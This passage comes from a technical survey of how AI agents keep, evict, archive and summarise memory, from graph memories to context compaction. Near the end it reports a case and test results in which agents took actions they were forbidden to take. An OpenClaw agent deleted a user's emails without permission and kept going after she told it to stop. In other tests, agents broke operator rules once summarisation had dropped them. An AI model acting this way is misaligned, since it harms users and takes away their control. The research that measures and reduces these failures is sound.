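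These scores don't show which eviction rule is best, because Kim and colleagues combined three eviction rules with three ways of answering and three ways of exploring, and reported only the best of the 27 combinations. The gap between graphs and networks also has other causes, since the graph agents had built-in search procedures while the networks had to learn both exploration and answering in 200 episodes.

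Moving objects had far fewer entries on the finished map than fixed objects, sometimes only one. The agent visited every room, so it saw every fixed object at least once, and the stored location remained correct. A moving object could leave before the agent arrived, and even if the agent saw it, later observations could push out the record. With a memory of 512 entries, missed sightings probably mattered more than eviction, because an episode produces only about 500 to 600 facts, including repeats. The delivery robot would similarly keep a staircase on its map more easily than a cleaning trolley that blocks a different corridor each hour.

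### Keeping hazards that are out of sight

An agent that rebuilds its graph from what it currently sees can forget a hazard even if the graph has no capacity limit. For example, when a robot turns away from a running tap, the tap disappears from the graph even though it is still running. Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* by editing the graph instead of rebuilding it.

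The nodes are household objects with changeable states such as "hot", "wet" or "switched on", and permanent tags such as "flammable" or "heat source". Edges record that one object is inside, on top of or next to another. After each action, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) updates only the objects involved in that action and the next planned one, along with their immediate neighbours. The model is instructed to keep an object's previous state if it can't see whether that state has changed.

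Safety rules describe dangerous patterns in the graph, such as a flammable object next to a heat source. When a rule matches, the agent receives instructions for removing the danger. Some rules also depend on the agent's next action. A dusty plate, for instance, matters only when the agent is about to put food on it.

Sima and colleagues tested the system on simulated household tasks with hidden risks. The table shows results for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. A safe success means completing the task and dealing with every risk. Lasting risks, such as a stove left on, are those the agent has to resolve after a risky action.

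| Version | Safe successes (%) | Lasting risks resolved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added memory | 18.4 | 46.2 |
| Graph only | 28.0 | 57.5 |
| Full system, graph rebuilt at every step | 40.0 | 72.3 |
| Full system, graph edited locally | 48.7 | 89.4 |

Editing the graph instead of rebuilding it added 8.7 points to the safe success rate. Remembering unseen hazards accounts for only part of this gain, because rebuilding the whole graph also caused more recognition errors. The second row matters just as much for memory design, because an agent can have a hazard in its graph and still fail to act on it. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the rules and instructions.

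Improving safety didn't lower the share of tasks completed, safely or not, which rose slightly from 69.3% to 71.3%. But the 20 rules covered only about 80% of the benchmark's risks, and the graph can't represent a danger for which it has no suitable state, tag or relation. The graph may also keep showing a hazard that is gone, as with local forgetting.

### Archiving nodes instead of deleting them

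An archived node stays in the graph, but the agent no longer retrieves it. *EvoGraph-Mem* (Qian and Ren, 2026) archives insights, which are general lessons a language-model agent draws from its tasks. Each insight is stored with lists of the tasks where it helped and the tasks where it failed. After every task, a language model decides whether to keep, archive or revise each insight the agent used. Revising an insight archives the old version and adds a corrected one.

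On planning games with GPT-4o-mini, the agent scored 26% when it could only add and keep insights, 34% when it could also archive them, and 31% when it could revise them as well. The full system, with all of these abilities, did best on the other two benchmarks, question answering and fact checking. It averaged 47.5% across all three, against 43.2% for G-Memory, an earlier graph memory that only adds insights. It used 6.4 million tokens, compared with 6.2 million for G-Memory and 3.7 million for an agent without memory.

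The archiving rule is stricter than it first appears. Qian and Ren rank insights by

r = s − λc,

where s counts related tasks that an insight helped with, c counts related tasks where it failed, and λ sets the penalty for failure. This suggests that a useful insight can survive an occasional failure. But under the published update rules, any failure that the model records also archives the insight, and a revised version starts with an empty list of failures. Every active insight therefore has c = 0, so the penalty never affects the ranking.

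One bad judgement can therefore remove a lesson that has helped many times. If the robot's warning about the fire door delayed a delivery, the model might archive the warning. None of the four operations (keep, archive, revise and add) restores an archived node. Qian and Ren acknowledge that noisy feedback can cause the system to archive useful insights. Archiving still has an advantage over deletion because a person can inspect the old node and reactivate it.

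Some designs protect the original evidence or certain kinds of node. *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026) describes a memory for long conversations that adds general facts to its graph but keeps the events behind them. If the language model invents something while generalising, the agent can check the original words. In one test, this consolidation added 540 nodes and 4,708 edges to the graph, so it does not save space.

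*TokenMizer* (2026) limits the size of the graph for an assistant's working sessions and evicts the least important nodes first. It pins goals, decisions, descriptions of the environment and data schemas, meaning it never evicts them. Errors are one of its 14 node types but aren't pinned, so a note about a past failure can still be evicted. Pinning by type protects a note about a hazard only if the agent files it under a pinned type.

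### When one change undermines other facts

A change to one fact can also undermine facts that don't mention it. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is free on Friday afternoon. The agent concludes that a 3 pm meeting is possible and plans to book it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. This contradicts only the fact that the user is free, so an agent that corrects nothing else may still book the meeting. Chao and colleagues found the same weakness in their tests of outdated memories.

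Wang and colleagues' system, StateGraph, records which facts depend on which. For each possible link, a language model judges whether the second fact would still hold if the first became false and everything else stayed the same. If it wouldn't, the dependency is strict. If the first fact only adds some support, the dependency is weak. When a fact changes, StateGraph follows the links and applies these rules:

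- If a strict dependency fails and nothing else supports the fact, mark it as outdated or in need of recalculation.
- If a weak dependency fails and nothing else supports the fact, mark it as uncertain.
- If independent support remains, keep the fact.

Wang and colleagues used 50 test cases to measure how accurately each system identified the facts that a change should invalidate. Their measure, F1, combines the share of flagged facts that were affected with the share of affected facts that were flagged. For facts one link away from the change, StateGraph scored 82.7% and CUPMem, a memory system from Chao and colleagues, scored 75.8%. For facts at least three links away, StateGraph scored 75.1% and CUPMem scored 49.1%.

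When StateGraph followed every link regardless of its strength and marked every dependent fact it reached as outdated, it wrongly invalidated 25.0% of the facts it should have kept, compared with 5.2% under the full rules. In a map, this error could leave the robot unable to plan, because one closed door would invalidate routes that don't go through it. If the robot fails to follow the links, it is left with a plan that relies on a door it already knows is closed.

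The depth results come from only 10 to 15 cases per level. The same language model proposes the links, checks them and looks for other support, so one misunderstanding can affect all three steps. StateGraph used about 12,500 tokens per case, compared with 90,600 for CUPMem and 3,500 for a simple searchable store. Wang and colleagues did not report whether the agent made better decisions with StateGraph.

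StateGraph marks old facts as outdated or historical instead of deleting them, so conclusions drawn from those facts keep their recorded support. An eviction rule in the same graph could remove that support. Suppose the robot evicts the full record of its near-fall to save space but keeps the warning derived from it. Nothing has shown the warning to be false, but a revision rule that treated missing evidence like contradicted evidence would invalidate it. The graph would therefore need to distinguish evidence that was wrong from evidence that was too large to keep, for example by leaving a small marker in place of the evicted record.

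## Deletion rules in the memory stores of language-model agents

Many language-model agents store past tasks as a list of episodes, without linking them in a state graph. The model's weights usually stay fixed, so the agent learns from one task to the next only by retrieving and reading old episodes.

### One cycle, from search to deletion

The agent in Reddy's experiments repeats five steps for every task. With a language model planning its routes, the delivery robot could do the same:

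1. A small model converts the new task, such as "take this parcel to the third-floor post room", into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. The agent compares this embedding with those of the stored tasks and retrieves the five closest episodes.
3. The language model reads these episodes along with the task, then acts until the task is over.
4. The agent writes a new record of the task, what it did and whether it succeeded.
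5. If the store now holds more than 50 records, a rule scores them all and deletes the lowest.

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v, which is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). Only the search can use it to compare records with a task, since deletion happens before the next task is known. A deletion rule has to rely on information such as a record's age, content, past use and past results.

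In *EMBER*, Li, Banerjee and Che (2026) measured how much the choice of what to keep affects an agent's answers, using 500 questions about long chat histories. The agent read each history without knowing the question, kept at most 8,192 tokens of it, and answered from those alone. Answers were scored by F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the most recent passages scored 0.083. EMBER, a system trained to choose passages in advance, scored 0.302. Keeping the passages that human annotators had marked as necessary for the question scored 0.450 with the same token limit.

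### Scores that began as search rankings

Many scoring rules for memory stores go back to *Generative Agents* (2023), which describes a simulated village whose characters are controlled by a language model. Each character ranks its memories by

score = recency + importance + relevance.

Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the character last retrieved the memory. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when it writes the memory. Relevance is the memory's cosine similarity to the current situation. The program rescales each score to a range of 0 to 1, then adds the three. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme.

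The village characters never delete anything, so the score only determines which memories enter the prompt. A deletion rule based on it would drop the relevance term and keep recency and importance. That could protect the memory of the delivery robot's near-fall. If the near-fall had the highest importance rating in the store, it would score at least 1 at any age, while a corridor trip with the lowest rating could score at most 1. But the model rates importance by how poignant an event is, on a scale from brushing teeth to a break-up, and it could reasonably give a low rating to the near-fall, in which a wheel went over a stair.

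Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, tested the three-part score as a rule for choosing what to keep. On a benchmark of long conversations, with room for only 128 tokens, it retained 10.0% of the evidence that the questions required, compared with 9.8% for keeping the newest records. They attribute this to the language model rating events by how memorable they are in general, whereas most questions depend on particular details.

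Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, designed a rule that does forget. They wanted a companion chatbot to seem more natural, and based the rule on a psychological model of human forgetting:

R = e^(−t/S).

The strength of a memory is R = e^(−t/S), where t is the time since the chatbot last recalled it, and S starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each recall. If t is in days, a memory that the chatbot has never recalled is down to 0.7% after five days. One that it has recalled four times, most recently five days ago, is still at 37%. The rule combines the ideas behind LRU and LFU, because both recent and frequent use protect a memory.

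Zhong and colleagues call their model exploratory and highly simplified. When no memories have been recalled, it ranks them purely by age. Lia and Mazumder tested how well such rankings separate the parts of a conversation needed to answer later questions from the rest. Decay and plain recency both scored 0.527 on one benchmark and 0.478 on another. A score of 0.5 is chance.

### Agents that copy their past

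A record can also do harm by staying. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this with three agents, all based on GPT-4o mini:

- a records agent, which writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records (2,392 tasks, with four past examples in each prompt)
- a driving agent, which plans a car's path for the next three seconds (2,000 tasks, one example)
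- an intrusion agent, which identifies the type of attack, if any, in a sample of network traffic (1,200 tasks, three examples).

All three agents tended to copy an old output more closely when the new task was more like the retrieved one. For the records agent, the researchers measured the similarity between outputs with a program that detects plagiarised code. Their graphs show running averages, which could rise together simply because the memory was growing, so the correlation alone is weak evidence.

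In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same examples as before but replaced the stored paths with the correct ones. The agent performed better from the start, which suggests that it had been copying mistakes. When it stored all its own outputs, the gap between the two versions widened over time, as copied mistakes went back into the store and became new examples.

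What an agent adds to memory can greatly affect its performance. With a fixed set of 100 good examples, the records agent answered 16.9% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 13.0% when it added every task it attempted, and rose to 38.9% when it added only those that passed a strict judge. The driving agent scored 40.5%, 32.5% and 50.9% under the same three conditions, while the intrusion agent changed little. The strict judge stood in for a human expert and compared each output with the correct answer, which a deployed agent wouldn't have.

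### Deleting by use and by usefulness

Xiong and colleagues then added deletion. Their first rule removes records that the agent seldom retrieves. At regular intervals, it deletes record i if

fᵢ(t) − fᵢ(t′) ≤ α,

where fᵢ(t) is the number of times the agent has retrieved the record by task t, and t′ is the start of the interval. For the records agent, the interval was 200 tasks and α was 0, so a record had to go if the agent hadn't retrieved it once in 200 tasks. The other two agents used an interval of 300 tasks and α = 1.

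The second rule removes records that accompany poor results. It deletes record i if

(1/fᵢ) × Σ Φ(qₘ, eₘ) ≤ β,

where the sum runs over the tasks for which the agent retrieved the record. Here qₘ is one of those tasks, eₘ is the agent's output, and Φ is the judge's score for it. The rule applies only after about five retrievals, to avoid condemning a record for one or two failures. With the strict judge, β was 0.7 for the records agent, so it deleted a record if no more than 70% of the tasks that used it had succeeded.

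The published formula for combining the rules multiplies the two conditions, which would delete only records that met both, and so fewer than either rule alone. But in the experiments, the combined rule left much smaller memories than the usefulness rule and slightly smaller ones than the usage rule, so it almost certainly deleted records that met either condition. The table shows each agent's success rate in per cent, with the final number of records in brackets.

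| Judge | Deletion rule | Records agent | Driving agent | Intrusion agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | None | 38.89 (1,012) | 50.94 (1,178) | 63.33 (860) |
| Strict | Usage | 39.04 (302) | 50.94 (467) | 61.83 (148) |
| Strict | Usefulness | 42.65 (784) | 51.81 (846) | 67.67 (755) |
| Strict | Both rules | 42.88 (248) | 49.81 (323) | 63.50 (82) |
| Weak | None | 31.35 (1,881) | 37.04 (1,161) | 60.67 (1,083) |
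| Weak | Usage | 30.30 (379) | 36.39 (426) | 59.58 (163) |
| Weak | Usefulness | 32.04 (1,818) | 34.02 (1,019) | 53.08 (1,115) |
| Weak | Both rules | 29.52 (377) | 35.63 (372) | 53.83 (160) |

Deleting by usage shrank the stores by 60 to 85% and never lowered scores by more than 1.5 points, so most records contributed little to average performance. Deleting by usefulness with the strict judge improved all three agents' scores, though the driving agent's gain of 0.9 points could easily be chance. The records this rule removed were poor examples. Even on similar tasks, the agent's new outputs had little in common with the outputs stored in them. Using both rules gave the records agent its best score and left a quarter of the records in its store.

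The usage rule also helped when the kind of task changed. The researchers sorted the tasks into three groups and presented one group after another. The records agent then did worse with the usefulness rule alone than with both rules together, probably because the usage rule deletes examples from the previous group. It would delete them even if the agent were going to need them later.

### When the judge is wrong

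The lower half of the table gives the results with a weak judge. For the records agent, the judge was just the agent's own signal that it had finished. For the other two, it was a language model that assessed the output without knowing the correct answer. With these weak judges, deleting by usefulness lowered the intrusion agent's accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%, below the 60.25% it achieved with its original 100 examples and no learning. The store ended up slightly larger than without deletion, so the drop came from having the wrong records rather than too few. The same judge decided what to add and what to delete, so it could accept bad examples and then delete good ones.

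Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, varied the error rate of the judge that labels which remembered statements are still valid. Each test question came with about ten statements, some of them outdated, such as a user's old address alongside the new one. The model answered either from all the statements or only from those labelled valid, plus the older ones if the question was about the past. Vinayaka began with correct labels and replaced more and more of them with random wrong ones.

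With correct labels, filtering raised the accuracy of three models by 19 to 23 percentage points. When about half the labels were wrong, it lowered accuracy by about 18 points. Filtering broke even when 67% to 76% of the labels were correct, depending on the model. But the overall error rate does not reliably predict whether filtering will help. A simple labelling program that was right 81% of the time, above the break-even point for all three models, gave GPT-4o mini no improvement.

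One reason is that some errors do more harm than others. In a separate test with Claude Haiku 4.5, Vinayaka introduced one kind of error at a time. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no filtering.

| Error rate | Outdated statements wrongly kept | Valid statements wrongly dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +18.0 | +4.7 |
| 40% | +10.7 | −3.3 |

A model that reads an outdated statement may still find the valid one beside it, but it can't use a statement that is missing. Keeping every statement and attaching the judge's labels improved GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 15.7 points when the labels were correct, but reduced it by 11.8 points when about half were wrong, because the model relied on them.

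A tight budget had a similar effect even with perfect labels. GPT-4o mini answered 59.8% of 102 questions correctly when it read every statement. With outdated statements removed and a limit of 40 words, it answered 48.0% correctly, because the limit often excluded the one statement it needed. Its accuracy rose to 74.5% at 60 words and 80.4% at 90 words.

Vinayaka recommends filtering only if it has improved answers in a trial under the same conditions. A policy chosen this way scored 65.5% on new questions, compared with 64.1% for always filtering and 56.9% for never filtering. Always filtering therefore gave most of the benefit without a trial, which requires questions with known answers. The statements in these tests were artificial, and a follow-up on new questions from a published benchmark was inconclusive (a gain of 3 points, with a confidence interval from −1 to 8).

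The filter in these experiments acts after the question arrives and leaves the store intact, so a wrong label affects only one answer. Deleting statements based on the same labels would make each mistake permanent.

### Ordinary tasks and noisy ones

Reddy compared several deletion rules on ALFWorld, the text-based household simulation, using an agent based on GPT-5 mini. His system, TraceRetain, uses the weighted score described earlier, with either the hand-set or the tuned weights. The score also depends on how few steps the episode took, how similar the record was to the tasks it was retrieved for, and how well those tasks went.

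On ordinary tasks, having a memory helped, but the differences between deletion rules were within the margin of error. In one run, deleting records at random did as well as deleting them by the hand-set score.

Reddy then made the memory noisy. After each real record, the program added three false ones that described the same task but contained a failed attempt. The table shows how many tasks were solved out of 100 (averaged over two runs for ordinary tasks) and the retrieval precision, which is the share of retrieved records that were relevant. Every rule except "keep everything" was limited to 50 records.

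| Rule | Solved, ordinary | Solved, noisy | Precision, ordinary | Precision, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 86.0 | 88 | – | – |
| Keep everything | 97.5 | 95 | 20.2% | 12.4% |
| FIFO | 96.0 | 94 | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| Hand-set score | 97.5 | 96 | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| Tuned score | 96.0 | 97 | 16.9% | 16.6% |

FIFO scored poorly on precision because false records filled three-quarters of its 50 slots, leaving 12 or 13 real ones. The scoring rules could identify the false records as failed and redundant and delete them first. With no deletion, all the real records remained, but the search often ranked the false ones higher because their task descriptions matched so well.

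The drop in precision had little effect on behaviour. FIFO's precision fell by three-quarters, yet the agent solved 94 tasks, and the confidence intervals for all the rules overlap. GPT-5 mini solved 88 tasks with no memory at all, so there was little room for any rule to help or harm. In a test on 50 new tasks, keeping everything gave by far the highest precision, 45.2%, but the agent solved 47 tasks, one or two fewer than with the other memory rules.

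The noisy test was also favourable to TraceRetain, as Reddy acknowledges, because the false records had exactly the features its score penalises. He ran the test only once, on a sequence that included some of the tasks used for tuning. The test shows that FIFO is vulnerable to a flood of bad records, but it does not measure how often real agents produce one.

### Learning what to keep

Instead of setting weights by hand, a designer can train a program to predict which records the agent will need. Lia and Mazumder did this for the steps of a task in progress. For each step, their program computes ten simple features and combines them into a probability,

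pᵢ = σ(θ·φᵢ),

where φᵢ is the list of features, θ the learned weights, and σ a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. It then keeps the steps with the highest pᵢ per token, up to a budget of 2,048 tokens, plus the five most recent steps.

The training labels come from the agent's own logs, so nobody has to mark the important steps by hand. A step counts as important if it introduced an identifier, such as a login token, that at least three later steps used. Agents using the learned rule completed more everyday app tasks than agents using FIFO under the same budget, but this advantage came entirely from the easier tasks. On the 63 hardest tasks, agents solved 11 with FIFO and 9 with the learned rule, a difference too small to show that FIFO is better on hard tasks.

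The labels also depend on the setting. For conversations, the researchers instead labelled a passage as important if it shared enough words with a later answer. A program trained on those labels ranked passages well, scoring 0.769 and 0.698 on the two benchmarks where ranking by recency was close to chance. When the researchers labelled conversation passages by reused identifiers, the scores fell to 0.620 and 0.527.

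EMBER uses a much larger program for the same purpose. A language model reads the history in pieces and selects short excerpts to keep word for word, each with search keys such as names and topics. In training, it receives a question only after it has finished reading, and its reward depends mainly on the quality of the final answer.

With a budget of 8,192 tokens, EMBER scored 0.302, compared with 0.177 for the best competing system and 0.050 for reservoir sampling. A smaller version of EMBER scored 0.241 with only 512 tokens. The full version still kept just 32% of the evidence the questions called for. Removing the search keys mainly affected retrieval, since EMBER kept almost as much evidence (30%) but the share that reached the prompt fell from 31% to 22%.

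Kang and colleagues treat deletion as a series of linked decisions, since a record deleted now can't help with any later question unless the agent pays to recover it. They score each step by

r = 4 × found + 64 × complete − stored − 12 × missed − 6 × recoverable − 6 × stale.

Every term is a number of tokens except "complete", which is 1 if the memory contains all the evidence for the current question and 0 otherwise. "Recoverable" is the part of the missed evidence that the agent can fetch again using extra resources.

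Researchers tested whether planning ahead matters using miniature problems with six memories, three slots and nine steps, small enough for a computer to find the best possible policy. When the same memories stayed useful throughout, choosing the best set for the current step was optimal. When needs changed over time, this policy deleted memories that were useless at that moment but needed later. It fell 31.5% short of the optimum, or 19.3% in a version with a higher penalty for recovering deleted records. A small trained network fell short by 10.1% and 5.7% in the two versions, and a hand-designed score by 11.3% and 6.6%.

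The network's advantage was greater on real benchmarks. With 128 tokens, it retained 56.1% of the needed evidence, against 40.1% for the hand-designed score and 9.8% for recency. These figures aren't comparable with EMBER's, because Kang and colleagues' agent is given the current question, but not the later ones, before it decides what to keep. Part of its task is therefore an ordinary search.

### Why warnings score badly

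Most of these rules favour records that the agent uses often or that accompany success. A record of a rare failure, such as the delivery robot's near-fall, is at a disadvantage at almost every stage.

A record of a failed attempt might never enter the store, because a strict judge like the one Xiong and colleagues use admits only successful attempts. Like Reddy's penalty for failure, this keeps the agent from copying mistakes but also makes it less likely to keep records that could warn it against them.

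If the near-fall does enter the store, the usage rule will probably remove it. Suppose one delivery in 1,000 resembles it closely enough for the search to retrieve it. The chance that 200 deliveries pass without a retrieval is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. The rule would then delete the record at its first check, however valuable it would have been on a similar delivery later.

Another problem with the usefulness rule is that it measures how well the agent did when it had the record, not how much the record helped. Suppose deliveries near the stairs succeed 30% of the time without the warning and 60% with it. The warning doubles the success rate, but 60% is below the 70% threshold, so the rule deletes the warning. The rule could keep a record of an easy corridor trip with a 95% success rate, even if that record made no difference. To avoid this, the agent would have to compare its success rates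 on similar tasks with and without the record, as in Behnam and Wang's randomised trials.

Learned rules can inherit the same bias from their training. Lia and Mazumder's labels require three later uses, so a detail that prevents one serious mistake counts as unimportant. In Kang and colleagues' formula, missing a token of evidence costs the same whether it concerns a staircase or a favourite film. Suppose a warning takes up 20 tokens and is all the evidence the agent needs on one occasion. Having it then is worth 20 × (4 + 12 + 6) + 64 = 504 points, and storing it costs 20 points per step. By this measure, a warning that the agent needs less than once in about 25 steps isn't worth storing even if there is room. To justify keeping it for 1,000 steps, the penalty for missing it would have to be about 987 per token instead of 12. (The trained network learns from labels of which records each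 question needed, so it doesn't follow this calculation exactly.)

None of these studies measured how often a rule deletes a failure record that would later have been useful. Reddy's precision measure counts a retrieved record as relevant only if the recorded attempt succeeded, so a rule could delete every failure record without scoring lower.

The nearest thing to such a test is an experiment by Li and colleagues in which one memory had to serve several questions about the same history. With room for 10% of the history, simple rules kept 11 to 12% of the evidence on average, but none for the worst-served question in each history. EMBER kept more than a quarter on average, but only about 3% for the worst-served question. An average over all questions would have hidden this loss, though the worst-served question wasn't necessarily about anything rare or dangerous.

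## What is lost when an agent's context is summarised

When an agent deletes a record from its memory store, the other records stay as they were. Compaction instead replaces the older part of the working context with a much shorter text. No rule scores each fact or instruction separately, so the agent keeps only what the summariser writes down of that part.

### How compaction works

Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot. In the morning, a caretaker sends it the message "Ask me before you use the third-floor fire door." By noon, the context holds this message, the records of 28 deliveries and thousands of lines of map and camera data. Compaction then takes four steps:

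1. The harness, which is the program that runs the model and its tools, detects that the context has reached a set size.
2. It asks a model for a summary, usually the same model that is doing the task.
3. It starts a new context with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the summary and, in some systems, the latest messages word for word.
4. It leaves out everything else. A full copy may remain on disk, but the model no longer receives it.

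Systems summarise an agent's context at different points. Anthropic's *Compaction* gives a default of 150,000 tokens, while a testing tool from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, summarises when the context window is 90% full. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, does so at 75% or lower, according to its *Compaction* documentation. Developers can also choose when to summarise, write their own summary prompt, or keep recent turns verbatim, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*.

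In its default request, Anthropic asks for anything that would help the model continue the task, such as the current state, next steps and lessons learned, but doesn't mention rules or prohibitions. The robot's summary might read "28 parcels delivered, 12 left, post room next". The caretaker's message is hours old, isn't a next step and isn't part of the system prompt, so it stays in the context only if the summariser includes it.

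A summary of a long history has little room for such details. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) measured summaries by four models. As the input grew from about 2,000 tokens to 98,000, the average summary grew only from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000, or from 48% of the original length to 3%. Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a "concise" one made little difference. Ten summaries of the same history also varied, and for all four models they were less alike at 96,000 tokens than at 4,000. One summary could therefore leave out the caretaker's message even if another summary of the same history kept it.

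The summariser may not receive the whole history either. OpenClaw limits the conversation text in each summary request to about 40,000 tokens. When the history is longer, half of that space goes to the newest messages and a quarter to the user's older messages, each cut to at most 2,000 characters. This favours the caretaker's message over the map data, but the summariser can still leave the message out.

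### Clearing tool outputs and evicting episodes

An agent can also free space without a summary. The method in Anthropic's *Context editing* clears the oldest tool results first, replacing each with a placeholder. The model can see from the placeholder that a result is missing and run the tool again. By default, the method removes only tool results, so the robot would lose the morning's map data but keep the caretaker's message. Anthropic reports that the method improved performance by 29% in an internal test of search agents.

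Clearing tool results doesn't shorten the conversation itself, so a long session may still need compaction. It also removes any rule the agent read in a file, because the file's contents arrived as a tool result. The agent can usually open the file again, but it can't repeat an observation of something that has since changed, such as a photograph of a door that was open and is now closed.

Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, evict whole episodes according to what depends on them. The agent marks the start and end of each episode as it works and labels it as exploration or action. For each action episode, it also names the explorations it relied on. When the context exceeds its limit, a fixed program applies these rules:

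- Evict the oldest finished action episode first, because its results still exist outside the context, for instance in an edited file.
- Evict an exploration only after every action episode that relied on it has gone.
- Within an episode, remove the least important material first: the model's reasoning from explorations, then search results and directory listings, then file contents and command outputs, and finally the whole episode.
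- Never evict a user's message.

An agent with an 80,000-token limit worked through 89 terminal tasks in a single session and solved 68.25%, while agents that started a fresh session for each task solved 68.40%. This suggests that eviction did little harm, although no task required memory of earlier ones. The comparison doesn't show that eviction beats compaction, because the fresh sessions never filled up.

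Semenov and Dorofeev directly compared evicting episodes with compaction only in a case study of three software projects, where eviction cost 23% less. In work on the Linux kernel, the summary made after the first task left out details of the code that the second task needed, so the agent using compaction had to look them up again. But both agents struggled with the final kernel task, and the one that evicted episodes needed help from a person.

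The method relies on the agent's own labels, so if the robot doesn't record that a delivery plan depended on its inspection of the landing, the program may evict the inspection while the plan is still in the context. With a tight limit of about 50,000 tokens, accuracy didn't fall measurably, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent kept re-reading material that the program had evicted.

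### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting emails from her inbox without permission. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent had worked well on a small test inbox. Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. She sent several messages telling it to stop, then ran to the computer that hosted it.

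The claim that compaction was the cause comes from Yue, who wasn't sure it was the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, but might have missed something. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop. Reports differ on the damage. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

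Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could cause this kind of failure in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent based on gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox task with the same instruction, and compacted its context once the context passed 100,000 tokens. The next message told the agent to continue but didn't authorise any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without permission afterwards.

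The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those. It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Some deletions probably remained because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary described the job as deleting promotional emails and spam, although the user had asked only for suggestions.

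### Removing and restoring the rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested the same problem on a wider range of tasks and models. In each of nine tasks, the agent received a rule, did a long series of harmless jobs, and was then asked to do something that required breaking the rule. For example, a company might forbid emails to outside addresses and then ask the agent to send a contract to an external lawyer. A program checked the agent's action for the forbidden effect, such as an outside address in the recipient field.

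Chen ran each task three times with each of seven models. No agent broke the rule when it was still visible in the full history. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30% of runs, and when they were never given the rule, they did the forbidden thing in 47%. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Chen deliberately used a tight word limit for the summaries, so these rates may be higher than in a system that allows longer ones. When the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

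Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for local rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on emailing reports, but by only 6 points for rules against widely recognised harms, such as revealing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse requests that would cause such harms even when no rule tells them to. The caretaker's message is a local rule, because a model would not learn from its training that permission is needed for this particular fire door.

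In a test with five of the models, agents never broke the rule when the summary had kept it (0 of 90 runs), but broke it in 38% of 315 runs when the summary had dropped it. These figures include runs in which outside content had influenced what the summariser dropped, which Chen shows is possible. This difference alone doesn't prove that the missing rule caused the violations, because a model that writes careful summaries might also behave more carefully.

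Chen therefore changed the summary and kept the agent the same. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted the rule and in none when Chen put it back into the same summary. The agent also obeyed the rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens, so the omission mattered more than the length of the history. That context was short, however, so a model might still overlook a visible rule in a much longer one.

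In another experiment, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent broke a local rule, with 15 runs per combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM's very low rate of rule-breaking came mostly from its own summaries. When it received a summary from DeepSeek or Claude instead, it broke the rule in more than half the runs. Chen goes too far in concluding that the summariser determines the result and the agent doesn't, because the rate with DeepSeek's summaries varied from 33% to 93% depending on the agent.

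Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system prompt, because the harness kept that prompt unchanged. But it raised violations by 50 points when the rule came from a user's message, 45 when it came from stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool's output. Storing a rule in memory therefore protects it only if the agent retrieves it again after compaction.

Keeping the oldest turn verbatim also prevented violations, but only because the tests put the rule in that turn. If the caretaker sent the message at ten o'clock, after several deliveries, this method wouldn't protect it. Keeping only the most recent turns was the worst of the four methods, with violations in 38% of runs.

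### Which instructions disappear

Wang and colleagues also measured how often summaries keep side constraints, their term for user instructions that limit how the agent does a task without changing its goal. They wrote 15 of these and inserted each into 50 long histories of three kinds: ordinary chats, tool use and online research. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of the inserted constraints.

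Retention fell sharply as histories grew longer. On the tool-use histories, it reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens, but the best open-weight model kept less than 40% at 100,000. Instructions near the end of a history usually survived more often than those at the start. Repeating an instruction also helped, though the benefit levelled off after about 30 repeats. In one test with gpt-oss-120b, adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 24% to 38%. Emphasis would therefore help the caretaker, but the summary would probably still lose the message.

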